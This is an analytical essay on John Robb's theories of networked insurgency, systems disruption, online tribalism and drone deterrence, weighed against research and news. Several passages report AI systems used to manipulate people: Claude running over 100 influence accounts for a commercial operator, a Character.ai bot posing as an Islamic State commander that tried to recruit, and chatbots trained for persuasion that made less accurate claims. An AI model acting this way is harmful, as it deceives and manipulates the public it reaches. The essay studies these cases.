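# John Robb on AI in networked conflict

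## Robb's theory of networks and war before AI

John Robb is an American writer on war and technology and the author of *Brave New War* (2007). He graduated from the US Air Force Academy, flew in special operations and left the service in 1992. In 1995 he became the first internet analyst at Forrester, a research firm. He later co-founded a company that rated online brokers and ran UserLand, an early maker of blogging software. He started the blog Global Guerrillas in 2004, and it continues as a newsletter on Substack. Robb reserves the later part of many posts for paying subscribers, so an account of his recent work written without a subscription can draw only on the free parts. The free part of *Drone Hedgehogs* (2026), for example, ends just before the post turns to guerrilla groups.

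Most of the vocabulary Robb now applies to AI comes from the blog's first years. He was then asking how dozens of small armed groups in Iraq, with no common commander, could hold off the American military.

### Open source warfare and the plausible promise

Robb's answer was open source warfare, a term he took from software that volunteers write together and anyone may copy or change. Many independent groups fight the same opponent, watch one another and copy what works. Any group that wants to fight can join. Tactics are the equivalent of source code, as Robb told Lebkowsky in *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities* (2011), and groups share them largely by using them in public. In a 2019 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, he compared the process to ants laying a chemical trail to food. Press coverage and home-made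 videos of a successful attack showed the other groups that a target was vulnerable, and they copied the attack until it stopped working.

Robb counted about 70 groups in Iraq, among them jihadists, nationalists, former members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party and criminals. By his account, they would have killed one another if left alone in a room, but the single aim of driving out the United States held them together. Robb calls such an aim the plausible promise, a goal that is simple enough for everyone to share and looks achievable. Leaders of the movement have authority only while they bring that goal closer. The other groups ignore anyone who tries to steer the movement elsewhere, or turn on them, as Robb says they did with al-Qaeda in Iraq. The movement dissolves once it has reached its goal.

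In *The Open-Source War*, a New York Times opinion article, Robb (2005) used this model to explain a puzzle in the American military's figures. The military reported killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, yet estimated the whole insurgency at 12,000 to 20,000 fighters. At the midpoints of both ranges, the military should have eliminated the insurgency every eight months, but attacks had risen steadily. Robb allowed that the official estimate might be too low. The figures also fit his other explanation, that small autonomous groups recombine after losses, so that neither those losses nor the death of a leader does lasting harm.

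### The OODA loop

The article also argued that the insurgents innovated faster than the American bureaucracy. This argument draws on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Orientation is the mental model a fighter uses to interpret events, and a bad model leads to bad decisions and actions. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has dealt with the previous change.

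Robb uses roadside bombs to illustrate speed, by which he means how quickly each side adapts. This has little to do with the pace of a single battle. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the United States had a $3 billion programme against the bombs and brought out new countermeasures every three to six months, while the insurgents needed two weeks to defeat each one. On those figures, each countermeasure worked for two weeks and then failed for at least ten weeks until its replacement arrived. Robb cited no source for the figures.

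Robb also used Boyd's terms to explain the purpose of sabotage. In *Standing Orders for Building Insurgency* (2009), he told insurgents to break networks because this disconnects an enemy from its allies and from itself. He made an exception for communications networks, which the insurgents need too. He later applied Boyd's loop to AI in the June 2026 post *Locking Down Autonomy*, which describes a human who supplies the orientation and an AI that carries out the task before the next adjustment.

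### Systems disruption and the $2,000 attack

Systems disruption is an attack on critical points of a network, such as a pipeline or power grid, that causes damage far greater than the cost of the attack. A passage of Brave New War on Daily Kos presents it as a way for guerrillas to fight states strategically without weapons of mass destruction. An early post on Global Guerrillas (2004) compared its return with that of other violence. In that comparison, car bombs and sniper fire bring a high return at first, but it falls as the press and the public grow used to them. Assassinations can set back reconstruction for a long time. Infrastructure attacks have by far the highest return, because they deprive a new government of money and of the services that would earn it legitimacy.

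The damage can spread well beyond the point of attack. In September 2004, an attack on one oil pipeline that fed a power plant led to a blackout across Iraq, according to a passage by Robb on the blog Isegoria. Saboteurs also learned to prolong such failures by destroying several transmission towers in a row and ambushing the repair crews. They sold the copper wire to fund the operation.

The cover of Brave New War puts a number on this leverage. In the summer of 2004 a small group blew up a section of Iraq's southern oil pipeline at an estimated cost of $2,000, and Iraq lost $500 million in oil exports:

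$500,000,000 ÷ $2,000 = 250,000

News reports from that June make the loss credible. PBS (2004) reported that exports through Basra had stopped, that repairs would take at least a week and that each day of the stoppage cost Iraq $60 million. Resilience's *Attacks hit Iraq oil export* (2004) carried an industry estimate of seven to ten days. At $60 million a day, the loss would be $420 million to $600 million.

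The $2,000 figure is the weaker part of the calculation because there was more than one attack. PBS was already reporting a second bombing in two days, and *Rebel Attacks Halt Oil Exports* (2004), from the trade journal Middle East Economic Survey, counted four attacks in three days on the southern and northern lines. A week without exports was also not typical. Iraq's interim prime minister, Iyad Allawi, said that saboteurs had attacked pipelines 130 times in seven months. *The Threat To Iraqi Oil*, from the Jamestown Foundation, gives his figure for the total loss as $200 million, while *Iraq oil pipelines attacked 130 times in 7 months*, from the campaign site HalliburtonWatch, gives it as $1 billion. If every attack cost $2,000, the two loss figures imply these returns:

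| Basis | Loss per attack | Loss per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, $500 million lost | $500 million | $250,000 |
| Four attacks, $500 million lost | $125 million | $62,500 |
| 130 attacks, $1 billion lost | $7.7 million | about $3,800 |
| 130 attacks, $200 million lost | $1.5 million | about $770 |

Even the first row counts delayed oil sales as lost ones. The $60 million a day was the market value of oil that Iraq could not ship, but Iraq could still sell much of it later. Repairs could be quick, and MEES's *Southern Oil Exports Resume At 1.7Mn B/D* (2004) reported that southern exports, halved by a fire on 3 July, had recovered by 7 July. The $2,000 covers the attack itself but not failed attempts, captured men or the goodwill of neighbours who let saboteurs return. The ratio also leaves out repair bills, guards and power cuts, which would raise it. Iraq's oil ministry put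 lost production from March 2003 to December 2004 at about $8 billion. The figure of 250,000 describes an exceptional week, but the leverage was real, and a return of several hundred to one is enough for Robb's argument.

Robb has stretched the measure much further. In a 2010 passage that Isegoria quotes, he credited MEND, a militant movement in the Niger Delta, with cutting Nigerian oil output by a million barrels a day in 2007. He blamed that cut for the $147 oil price, a surge in American mortgage defaults and the financial panic of 2008, and calculated that tens of thousands of dollars in spending had caused tens of trillions in damage. His calculation attributes the entire financial crisis to one suspected contributor.

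### Superempowerment and the hollow state

Cheap sabotage matters more if a small group can carry it out. Robb uses "superempowerment" for the ability of an individual or small group to do with cheap technology what once took a large organisation. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman coined the phrase "super-empowered" individuals. Fabius Maximus noted this in *Empowered individuals and super empowered ones* (2007) and objected that individuals have always been able to alter history. Robb's version is narrower, because it depends on technology and global trade. In extracts from the book in Daily Kos' *John Robb tracks Global Guerrillas*, Robb identifies the superempowered group, rather than another state, as the main threat, and mentions a games console with enough processing power to guide a missile.

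In a post that the blog Zenpundit quotes, Robb also predicted that the size of group needed for global warfare would keep falling over the following decade, until such groups had weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The 2019 drone attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq supports his claims about cost more than his forecast about group size. Robb treated it as a case of systems disruption, but he attributed it in part to a state, Iran.

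A government under constant attack of this kind may survive as what Robb calls a hollow state, which keeps its laws and offices but has lost the loyalty and competence that made it work. In his 2009 account, preserved in P2P Foundation's *Hollow State*, Robb contrasts this with a failed state such as Somalia and gives Mexico as his example. Mexico still had an army, a seat in international bodies and regions where life looked normal, but in Robb's view it had in practice given up large areas to armed networks. Sullivan (2010), in *Criminal Insurgency in the Americas*, used the term for zones where cartels and gangs challenge the state's legitimacy.

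Robb later gave a different cause for hollow states and applied the idea more widely. In the version on P2P Foundation's *Hollow-State Re-Tribalization*, states hollow out when they discard nationalism and citizens transfer their loyalty to rival identities that form online. By this account, most countries are now hollow states, with China as an exception. This is harder to test than the claim about Mexico, where an observer could at least check who controlled a given province.

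### Arquilla and Ronfeldt on swarming

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt wrote about networks at war before Robb did. In 1996 they used the word netwar for irregular conflict, from terrorism and crime to militant activism, in which networks fight hierarchies. In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2000, they added a doctrine called swarming, a coordinated attack from all directions by many small, dispersed units that can converge on a target repeatedly. They compared it with the melee, the massed assault and manoeuvre, and argued that it needs the most information of the four. Their cases included the activists who organised over the internet and shut down the opening day of the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. But they wrote mainly for the American military, which they wanted to rebuild around platoon-sized "pods".

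Swarming in this sense is deliberate and relies on rapid communication between the units. Robb's insurgents needed neither a shared plan nor direct contact, and he told Lebkowsky that many did not know they were taking part in an open source war. Robb added an account of how such groups stay together and learn without a command, and an economic argument about what they should attack. His description of Iraq was less distinctive. Arquilla (2005), in *Evolution of attack*, also called the resistance loosely organised and largely leaderless, about a year after Robb's first posts on the subject.

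### Early reception

Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine and security consultant, recommended *Brave New War* without reservation in Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007). He called it a "rather brilliant synthesis" of netwar, swarming and related theories. He highlighted the book's point that guerrillas gain more from partial disruption than from destruction, because disruption drains a state without provoking an overwhelming response. He referred readers to other authors for the fighters' motives.

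Sceptics doubted that much of Robb's theory was new. Maria (2010), in *Money for old rope?*, asked how his guerrillas differed from those of Michael Collins in Ireland ninety years earlier. A commenter answered that Collins ran a central command and mostly ambushed people instead of sabotaging systems. Maria replied that Collins had only limited success imposing order on units that had formed themselves. In a 2011 discussion under Hoffman's review, another commenter complained that the label covered so many conflicts, from Mexico to Tunisia, that it explained none of them. The complaint has some force, since knowing that groups are organised in the same way explains little about why they are fighting.

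A more damaging objection comes from Elkus and Burke (2010), who argued in *A Question of Super-Empowerment* that even severe disruption does not matter if policy stays the same. Their examples were the WikiLeaks disclosures and the Rolling Stone article about General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan. Both caused an uproar, but neither significantly changed war policy. Although these media scandals do not test sabotage directly, the distinction between disruption and policy change applies equally to sabotage. Lost oil revenue is a means to an end, and the cost ratio does not measure whether the attackers achieved that end. Robb himself was cautious on this point in his 2004 post, writing that guerrillas could keep a failed state from recovering but that it remained to be seen whether they could bring down a weak one.

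Robb does not seem to have answered Elkus and Burke directly. His closest reply is his 2011 account of the plausible promise, in which a movement needs only to achieve its one simple goal. Egypt's protesters wanted to remove Hosni Mubarak, and they succeeded. But by Robb's own rule, the movement then dissolves and ignores any leader who has further plans. The army took power in Egypt two years later. This suggests that open source movements can remove a ruler, but that a better organised group may decide what comes next.

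States also adapt, as Robb expected. In his 2005 article, he saw few fault lines in the Iraqi insurgency and proposed using Shiite and Kurdish militias against it, though he warned that this would do horrible harm to Iraq. By October 2007, according to Linuxlookup's *Open sourcing the US military*, he was describing how the Americans funded and partnered with many local groups. He was right about the use of local groups, but some of them were Sunni and had recently been insurgents, so the insurgency had more fault lines than he had thought.

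### From insurgency to elections

By 2011 Robb was applying the theory to unarmed movements. He gave Lebkowsky Iraq and Mexico as violent examples, Nigeria as a partly violent one, and the Arab uprisings as non-violent ones, at least early on. A new form of protest could spread by imitation, as a bomb design had.

In the 2019 interview he extended the idea to American elections, describing Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as an open source insurgency whose plausible promise was the rejection of the political establishment. In his account, hundreds of online groups tried out jokes, images and lines of attack, and Trump broadcast those that caught on. The Democrats had more money and professional staff, but central control slowed them down. Robb also explained this in Boyd's terms, saying that Trump moved from one disruption to the next before his opponents could build momentum against any of them.

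The parallel with Iraq is loose in places. No one represented all 70 Iraqi groups, whereas Trump was a visible leader with a party's nomination. His movement also did not dissolve when it won. Robb told The Jim Rutt Show that it had gone largely dormant and would revive for the next election, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier rule. His later idea of networked tribalism fits better, because a lasting enemy can hold a group together after any single victory.

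Robb described a second leaderless network, the "resistance", which opposed Trump's supporters through moral pressure. It pushed parties, companies and the media to exclude people who violated its values, and its members wanted technology firms to censor the other side, partly automatically. Robb thought this was effective and feared it would lead to a stagnant society that allowed no deviance. He later developed this fear into the idea of the Long Night.

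## Networked tribalism and AI-made propaganda

Networked tribalism is Robb's name for online political groups that share an enemy and interpret all news through their opposition to it. He dates it to the 2016 presidential campaign. His fullest account is in *Tribal Terrorism* (April 2026), a post about the attempts to kill Donald Trump and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

### From overload to violence

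Robb starts with packetized media, his term for news and opinion that arrive as a flood of short, disconnected items. A newspaper puts events in some order for its readers, but a social media feed leaves most of that work to users, who cannot do it for hundreds of items a day. A tribe offers a shortcut, a set of patterns that its members have built together. Members can make sense of an item at once by fitting it into one of these patterns. The tribe thus supplies the orientation step of Boyd's OODA loop.

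After the shooting at Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, some of his opponents suspected that he had staged it, while some of his supporters suspected that the authorities had let it happen. Robb discussed these tribal conspiracy theories and a wider breakdown in collective sense-making in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 254 John Robb on What Went Wrong with America*.

Robb says older tribes told stories about where they came from, what they had overcome and why they were better off together. The online tribe's patterns centre on its enemy, an approach he likens to fascism. Members search everything the enemy says and does for material that makes the enemy look evil. Eventually they see outsiders as less than human, which lowers the barriers to killing them. Some people then become assassins without a recruiter or a commander.

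Robb borrows part of this from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who popularised the phrase "global village" in the 1960s. Robb's villagers are petty, vindictive and ready to burn witches and heretics. Many people use the phrase more hopefully, but McLuhan also expected the village to produce more disagreement, so Robb is closer to him than they are. Robb adds two other causes. He says that globalisation has hollowed out the nation-state, and that new technologies, including AI, are causing depression, anxiety and delusion.

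Robb's claim that dehumanisation leads to murder is the least supported step in his argument. He lists five incidents between July 2024 and April 2026, and writes that every attacker's manifesto is full of tribal pattern matching. But Thomas Crooks, the gunman at Butler, left no known manifesto. The FBI reported no clear motive and found that he had searched online for events held by both Trump and Joe Biden. Robb also lists only attacks on Trump and his allies, omitting the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and her husband in June 2025. If the mechanism is real, it should work on both sides, so a fair test would include her case.

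### Red and blue networks

Robb calls the online coalitions around the American right and left the red network and the blue network. In *The Long Night Returns* (December 2025), he described X, formerly Twitter, as the red network's centre of gravity since 2015 and Trump as its plausible promise. A network can still split when its members share an enemy. *The Hard Fork* (June 2025) describes how the red network almost collapsed over a war with Iran. The title refers to a software fork, in which some developers split off and take the code in a different direction. The blue network was in worse condition. Robb had called it "shattered" in April 2025, as the red network had been in 2021.

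Such a coalition acts through a network swarm, in which many loosely connected participants converge online on one target without central direction. This kind of swarm needs little more than a visible target, unlike the military swarm that Arquilla and Ronfeldt describe.

The best documented case is the mobilisation against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Ukraine digital army brews cyberattacks, intel and infowar* (Bajak, 2022) describes a volunteer corps of several hundred hackers who also gathered intelligence from the public and countered Russian messaging. One of them, Roman Zakharov, called it "a self-organizing swarm". Asia Times describes a second group, the North Atlantic Fella Organization, as leaderless and decentralised. Its members mocked Russian propaganda with jokes and cartoon dogs. Meanwhile, customers and employees pressed Western companies to leave Russia.

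Robb thought this mobilisation was dangerous. In *The Perma-War* (2022), he argued that the United States had stumbled into an open-ended war against "anti-democratic forces" in which it would lose far more than it gained. The war, as he described it, included the new cold war with Russia, pressure on China to help disconnect Russia, and a campaign against Trump's supporters at home.

The swarm's practical effect is less certain. The Blaze Media opinion article *The swarm attack against Russia has turned out to be a psyop* cites research from the University of St. Gallen and the IMD institute that found only 8.5% of EU and G7 companies had divested from Russia. The figure for American companies was 18%. Divestment is a strict measure, since a company could stop most of its business in Russia and still own a subsidiary there. Even so, the figures suggest that public pressure produced many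 more announcements than exits. The campaign was also not wholly leaderless, since Ukraine's government openly called for volunteer hackers and Western governments imposed the sanctions that made business in Russia difficult.

### Where AI enters

Robb worried about AI in these networks before he wrote about chatbots as companions. *‘Global Guerillas’ Looks at Emerging Tech Threats*, an undated notice from the Boston Global Forum's AI World Society, reports that he predicted more weaponised social media and "AI terrorist networks". These would be algorithms and chatbots that could recruit people, coordinate attacks and possibly carry them out.

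In his later posts, Robb gives AI a larger and more ordinary role. In *AI Media* (June 2025), he predicted that AI-generated content and interactivity would soon dominate packetized media. That February, he had already held a video discussion about social AIs, his term for AIs that act as lasting companions, colleagues, tutors or advisers. By December 2025, he estimated that about a billion people were using AIs in these roles. A social AI could influence its user through months of private conversation, much longer than the few seconds of attention a post gets.

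AI companies did turn to companions and agents for the mass market, but Robb's explanation for the rise of these social AIs has not held up. In *An Economic Singularity* (October 2025), he wrote that slowing progress in AI models had pushed companies in this direction, and that the companions and agents stayed coherent for only hours. Eight months later, he was describing AIs that could complete about 16 hours of work without supervision.

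He also thought an AI company might give the blue network a new platform. In April 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was developing a social network similar to X. Slashdot's summary of the report, *OpenAI is Building a Social Network*, describes an early prototype with a feed built around ChatGPT's image generation. Days later, in *Reviving the Blue Network*, Robb suggested that such a launch could end the blue network's disarray. That September, OpenAI released Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, but it was intended for entertainment. By December, Robb expected the blue network to try to revive itself by controlling X.

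These posts combine three claims that need separate evidence: that AI produces more propaganda, makes it more persuasive, and can coordinate a swarm.

### The volume of propaganda

There is good evidence that AI increases the volume of propaganda. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compares the output of a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write articles. The site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. Survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

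Armed groups have taken up the same tools. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an English-language magazine published by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, advised supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but not to share sensitive information with them. ISIS-K had previously been sceptical of such technology. CTC Sentinel (2026), in a survey of recent papers, adds concerns about convincing deepfakes, more efficient targeting and ways to evade moderation of terrorist content. These are mostly potential uses, and there is less evidence of how often extremists use AI in these ways.

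Producing more propaganda does not by itself create an audience for it. In a 2024 report on five covert influence operations that had used its models, OpenAI rated none above the second level of a six-level scale of impact. Operations at that level post on several platforms, or reach several communities, without spreading widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) describes more operations, including Chinese and Russian ones. Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator, said that AI had not generally brought these operations more engagement.

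Company reports are incomplete because a company can monitor only its own models. Propagandists can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no company will see their prompts. Robb (2023) nevertheless called open source AI the only safe kind and closed AI dangerous in *AI at the Crossroads*, published just after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Open models spread power more widely, as he wants, but they also make the volume of AI propaganda harder to measure.

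### The persuasiveness of propaganda

The largest experiments found that chatbots can change political opinions, though usually by modest amounts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a short message written by the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

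Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) describes experiments during real election campaigns in which voters were randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research had measured for video advertisements. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely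 Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

Trump voters' movement towards Harris is awkward for Robb's theory. If tribe members fitted every argument into a pattern hostile to the enemy, a chatbot arguing for that enemy should fail or backfire. The weaker effects in the United States are compatible with his theory, since he regards American politics as strongly tribal. But Americans also knew both candidates well and may have had firmer opinions of them.

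The experiments support Robb more on interactivity. *AI Media* predicted that both content and interaction would come from AI, and interaction had the larger effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison. But the participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, which a campaign would struggle to get from people scrolling through a feed. Social AIs could overcome this problem because their users start the conversations themselves and return daily. Neither study tested months of conversation with a trusted companion. Both used models now more than a year old, although the small effect of model size suggests that training a model to persuade matters more than its general ability.

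Persuasion can also work against a tribe. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A social AI's effect on networked tribalism therefore depends heavily on what its makers train it to argue for, and that choice matters even more in Robb's account of the Long Night.

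### Coordinating the swarm

Older networks of automated accounts repeat one script, which makes them fairly easy to detect. Newer language models could run thousands of accounts with different personalities that join a community, learn which arguments work there, change tactics together and create the appearance of a consensus. This would give a small group something close to the swarm Robb describes, without the thousands of volunteers. Much of the writing on such AI swarms still warns about them without measuring their effects.

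*Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an early AI-managed swarm. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral. The operator seems to have wanted slow, lasting contact, so the lack of a viral post does not mean it failed. AI had automated the management of the swarm, but no one had shown that the swarm changed opinions. The swarm also had a central operator, unlike the volunteers of 2022.

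In *Igniting Minneapolis* (early 2026), Robb described a network of people rather than bots, made up of activists who opposed raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Residents sent in photographs, number plates and locations by phone, and a database automatically alerted activists near a raid. Federal agents shot and killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during the confrontations that followed. The deaths caused widespread outrage, but Robb judged that they had not started a national movement on the scale of the 2020 George Floyd protests. He was writing only about a week after Pretti's death, which was early to judge. If he was right, software can bring a crowd to a street quickly, but better coordination does not make a protest spread across a country.

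The prediction that chatbots would recruit terrorists has less support. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, talked to a chatbot on the app Character.ai that its creator had presented as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. GNET (2025), the publication of a research network on extremism and technology, called the experiment "crude but telling" and questioned the evidence for the terrorist chatbot. Hall had gone looking for such a chatbot, and his experiment shows that one can make a recruitment pitch but doesn't measure how often anyone accepts.

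Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021. According to GNET (2024), he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had created on the companion app Replika. No organisation sent him, so he resembles Robb's self-mobilised assassin. But his stated motive was revenge for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, a grievance much older than packetized media. The case suggests that a companion chatbot can become part of an attacker's private world, but it offers little evidence about whether a tribe or a chatbot gave Chail the idea.

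More capable agents could change this. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* argues that the next major challenge, beyond the production of extremist content, may be systems that can plan, remember context and direct other agents. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* suggests adoption may be slow because failure can destroy a terrorist group, so most groups prefer proven weapons such as guns, bombs and vehicles. But it notes that groups do adapt, as the Islamic State did with social media. Robb's theory of open source warfare allows for both caution and adaptation, since no group has yet had a clear success with an AI recruiter for others to copy.

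### Other causes of polarisation and violence

Political violence in the United States can happen without social networks. Assassins killed John F. Kennedy in 1963 and Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy in 1968. Two women tried to shoot Gerald Ford in September 1975, and a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in 1981. Only some of these attackers had political motives. Mental illness, personal grievances and easy access to guns also help explain both the old attacks and the recent ones.

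It is similarly unclear whether the internet caused polarisation. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet Use Is Not Associated with Faster Growth in Political Polarization among US Demographic Groups*, found that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet, especially those over 65. Robb could answer that their data stop at about the time he says networked tribalism began, and that television can spread a tribe's patterns to people who are rarely online. The second answer is plausible, but it makes the network less central to his theory.

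Exposure to propaganda is also a poor measure of its effect. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 American Twitter users who could have seen posts by Russian government trolls during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the heavily exposed were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. For Robb, propaganda that reaches committed supporters still matters, because it gives them new material for their patterns. A study of changed votes would not detect all of this reinforcement.

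The best evidence for that claim concerns feed algorithms, an older use of AI than chatbots. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change what 1,256 users of X saw for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic measures, up or down the feed. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. A steady supply of posts about the enemy seems to increase hostility, as Robb's mechanism requires, but a two-point change is much smaller than dehumanisation would imply.

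Robb's best answer to the objections about violence is that very few people need to be violent. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If tribal media moved one in ten million of them to attempt an assassination, there would be 26 attackers, yet no survey or persuasion experiment could detect the change. Such small numbers also make his claim hard to disprove. Investigators would have to establish what each attacker had read, whom or what they had talked to, and whether they already wanted to kill.

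## Autonomous weapons and agents as leverage for the weaker side

Robb also expects AI to shift military power towards weaker states and small groups. His argument extends the older one about pipeline sabotage, with drones in place of explosives:

1. Autonomy, the ability of a weapon or AI system to carry out a task of many steps without human direction, is becoming cheap and is spreading worldwide.
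2. Cheap weapons do far more damage than they cost when they hit the critical points of a network.
3. A force that disperses its commanders, factories and stockpiles can survive retaliation and keep attacking.
4. A weaker side with these advantages can therefore deter a stronger one.

In *Drone Deterrence* (March 2026), Robb wrote that everything except the conclusion came from *Brave New War*. He had long expected machines to choose their own targets. An early post, preserved in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Autonomous Drones*, discusses an unmanned Northrop Grumman aircraft. Robb predicted that its "kill decision" would keep getting better and cheaper, and that such an aircraft would one day direct thousands of smaller drones.

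### Zero-day warfare and Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025, in an operation known as Spider Web, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near four Russian air bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Two weeks later, in *Zero-Day Warfare Is Here*, Robb cited Spider Web and Israel's attack on Iran that month as evidence that a form of war he had predicted had arrived and was "proving decisive".

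In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not know about until someone exploits it. In *Inching Towards a Zero-Day War*, Robb (2025) explains how a war could work the same way. Attackers first place people, hidden drones or dormant software inside the target country. They then strike critical points in its power, transport and communications networks, and the failures spread until the country cannot act for days or weeks. Robb expects this to open the way for an invasion, delay a mobilisation or provoke a damaging overreaction, rather than to win a war alone. His example is China disabling American networks long enough to take Taiwan.

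Robb first published this description in February 2024, and Spider Web closely matched the part about infiltration. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on trucks. Russian drivers delivered the cabins without knowing what was inside. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks.

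Estimates of the damage differ. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft and did up to $7 billion in damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). American officials said no more than 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official gave a total close to Ukraine's in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025).

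Sources agree much more closely on how many aircraft Russia lost for good. Ukraine's General Staff listed 12, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia lost 12 aircraft, Ukraine's military claims days after drone strike* (2025). *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) counts 11 strategic bombers, a figure supported by satellite and video evidence.

CSIS puts the cost of each drone at $600 to $1,000. At the higher price, and with Ukraine's own damage figure, the return was:

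$7 billion ÷ (117 × $1,000) ≈ 60,000

If Ukraine destroyed only ten aircraft of average value, the damage falls to about $1.7 billion and the ratio to about 15,000. Neither ratio includes the cost of the trucks, explosives or 18 months of planning. But even if the whole operation had cost $10 million, Ukraine would have destroyed $170 worth of aircraft for every dollar it spent. Robb's claim that such attacks can do damage worth "millions of times" their cost greatly overstates this case, but the leverage was still very large.

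The operation is weaker evidence for systems disruption, because most of the known damage was to the aircraft. Weaver (2025) predicted that paranoia about further attacks would also disrupt Russia's internal economy. The attack did not decide the war. Russia replied with nearly 500 drones and missiles, according to The Soufan Center (2025). The two sides were still fighting a year later, and *The Culminating Point?* (Ryan, 2026) described smoke rising from Moscow's oil refinery after the largest drone attack on the city since the invasion.

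Israel's attack on Iran fits the theory better. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes how Israel combined drones already in place with modern fighter aircraft to strike leaders, air defences and missile sites. It compares this with British and American sabotage in the Second World War, which also prepared the way for conventional forces. But Israel's air force was much stronger than Iran's. Robb had earlier called Israel's use of exploding devices against the Lebanese group Hezbollah a zero-day attack too. Surprise attacks of this kind depend on preparation and good intelligence, and the stronger side often has more of both.

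### Drone deterrence in Iran

Robb's main evidence for deterrence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. An analyst in Wise's *We're in a New Kind of War* said the attackers had won control of the air within two days. Iran nevertheless closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most of the Gulf's oil, and kept hitting targets across the region.

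On 18 March, Israel bombed processing plants at Iran's South Pars gas field. The next day, Iran hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest export complex for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar said the attack would reduce its export capacity by 17% for three to five years. By Robb's account, the United States and the Gulf states then threatened Iran in public but pressed Israel in private to stop attacking such targets. Robb interprets this through the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of deterrence, in which a threat must be credible and the enemy must believe that restraint will keep it safe. Robb concludes that Iran set a limit on the war even though it had no working navy or air force.

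In a longer extract from the post, in P2P Foundation Wiki's *John Robb on the Distributed Drone Deterrence Strategy Practiced by Iran*, Robb estimated that Iran had blocked more than 10 million barrels of oil a day and "the majority of LNG exports", stranded over 3,000 ships and destroyed more than $3 billion of American military equipment. He compared the resulting deterrence to nuclear deterrence, and the war's role in demonstrating it to that of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings.

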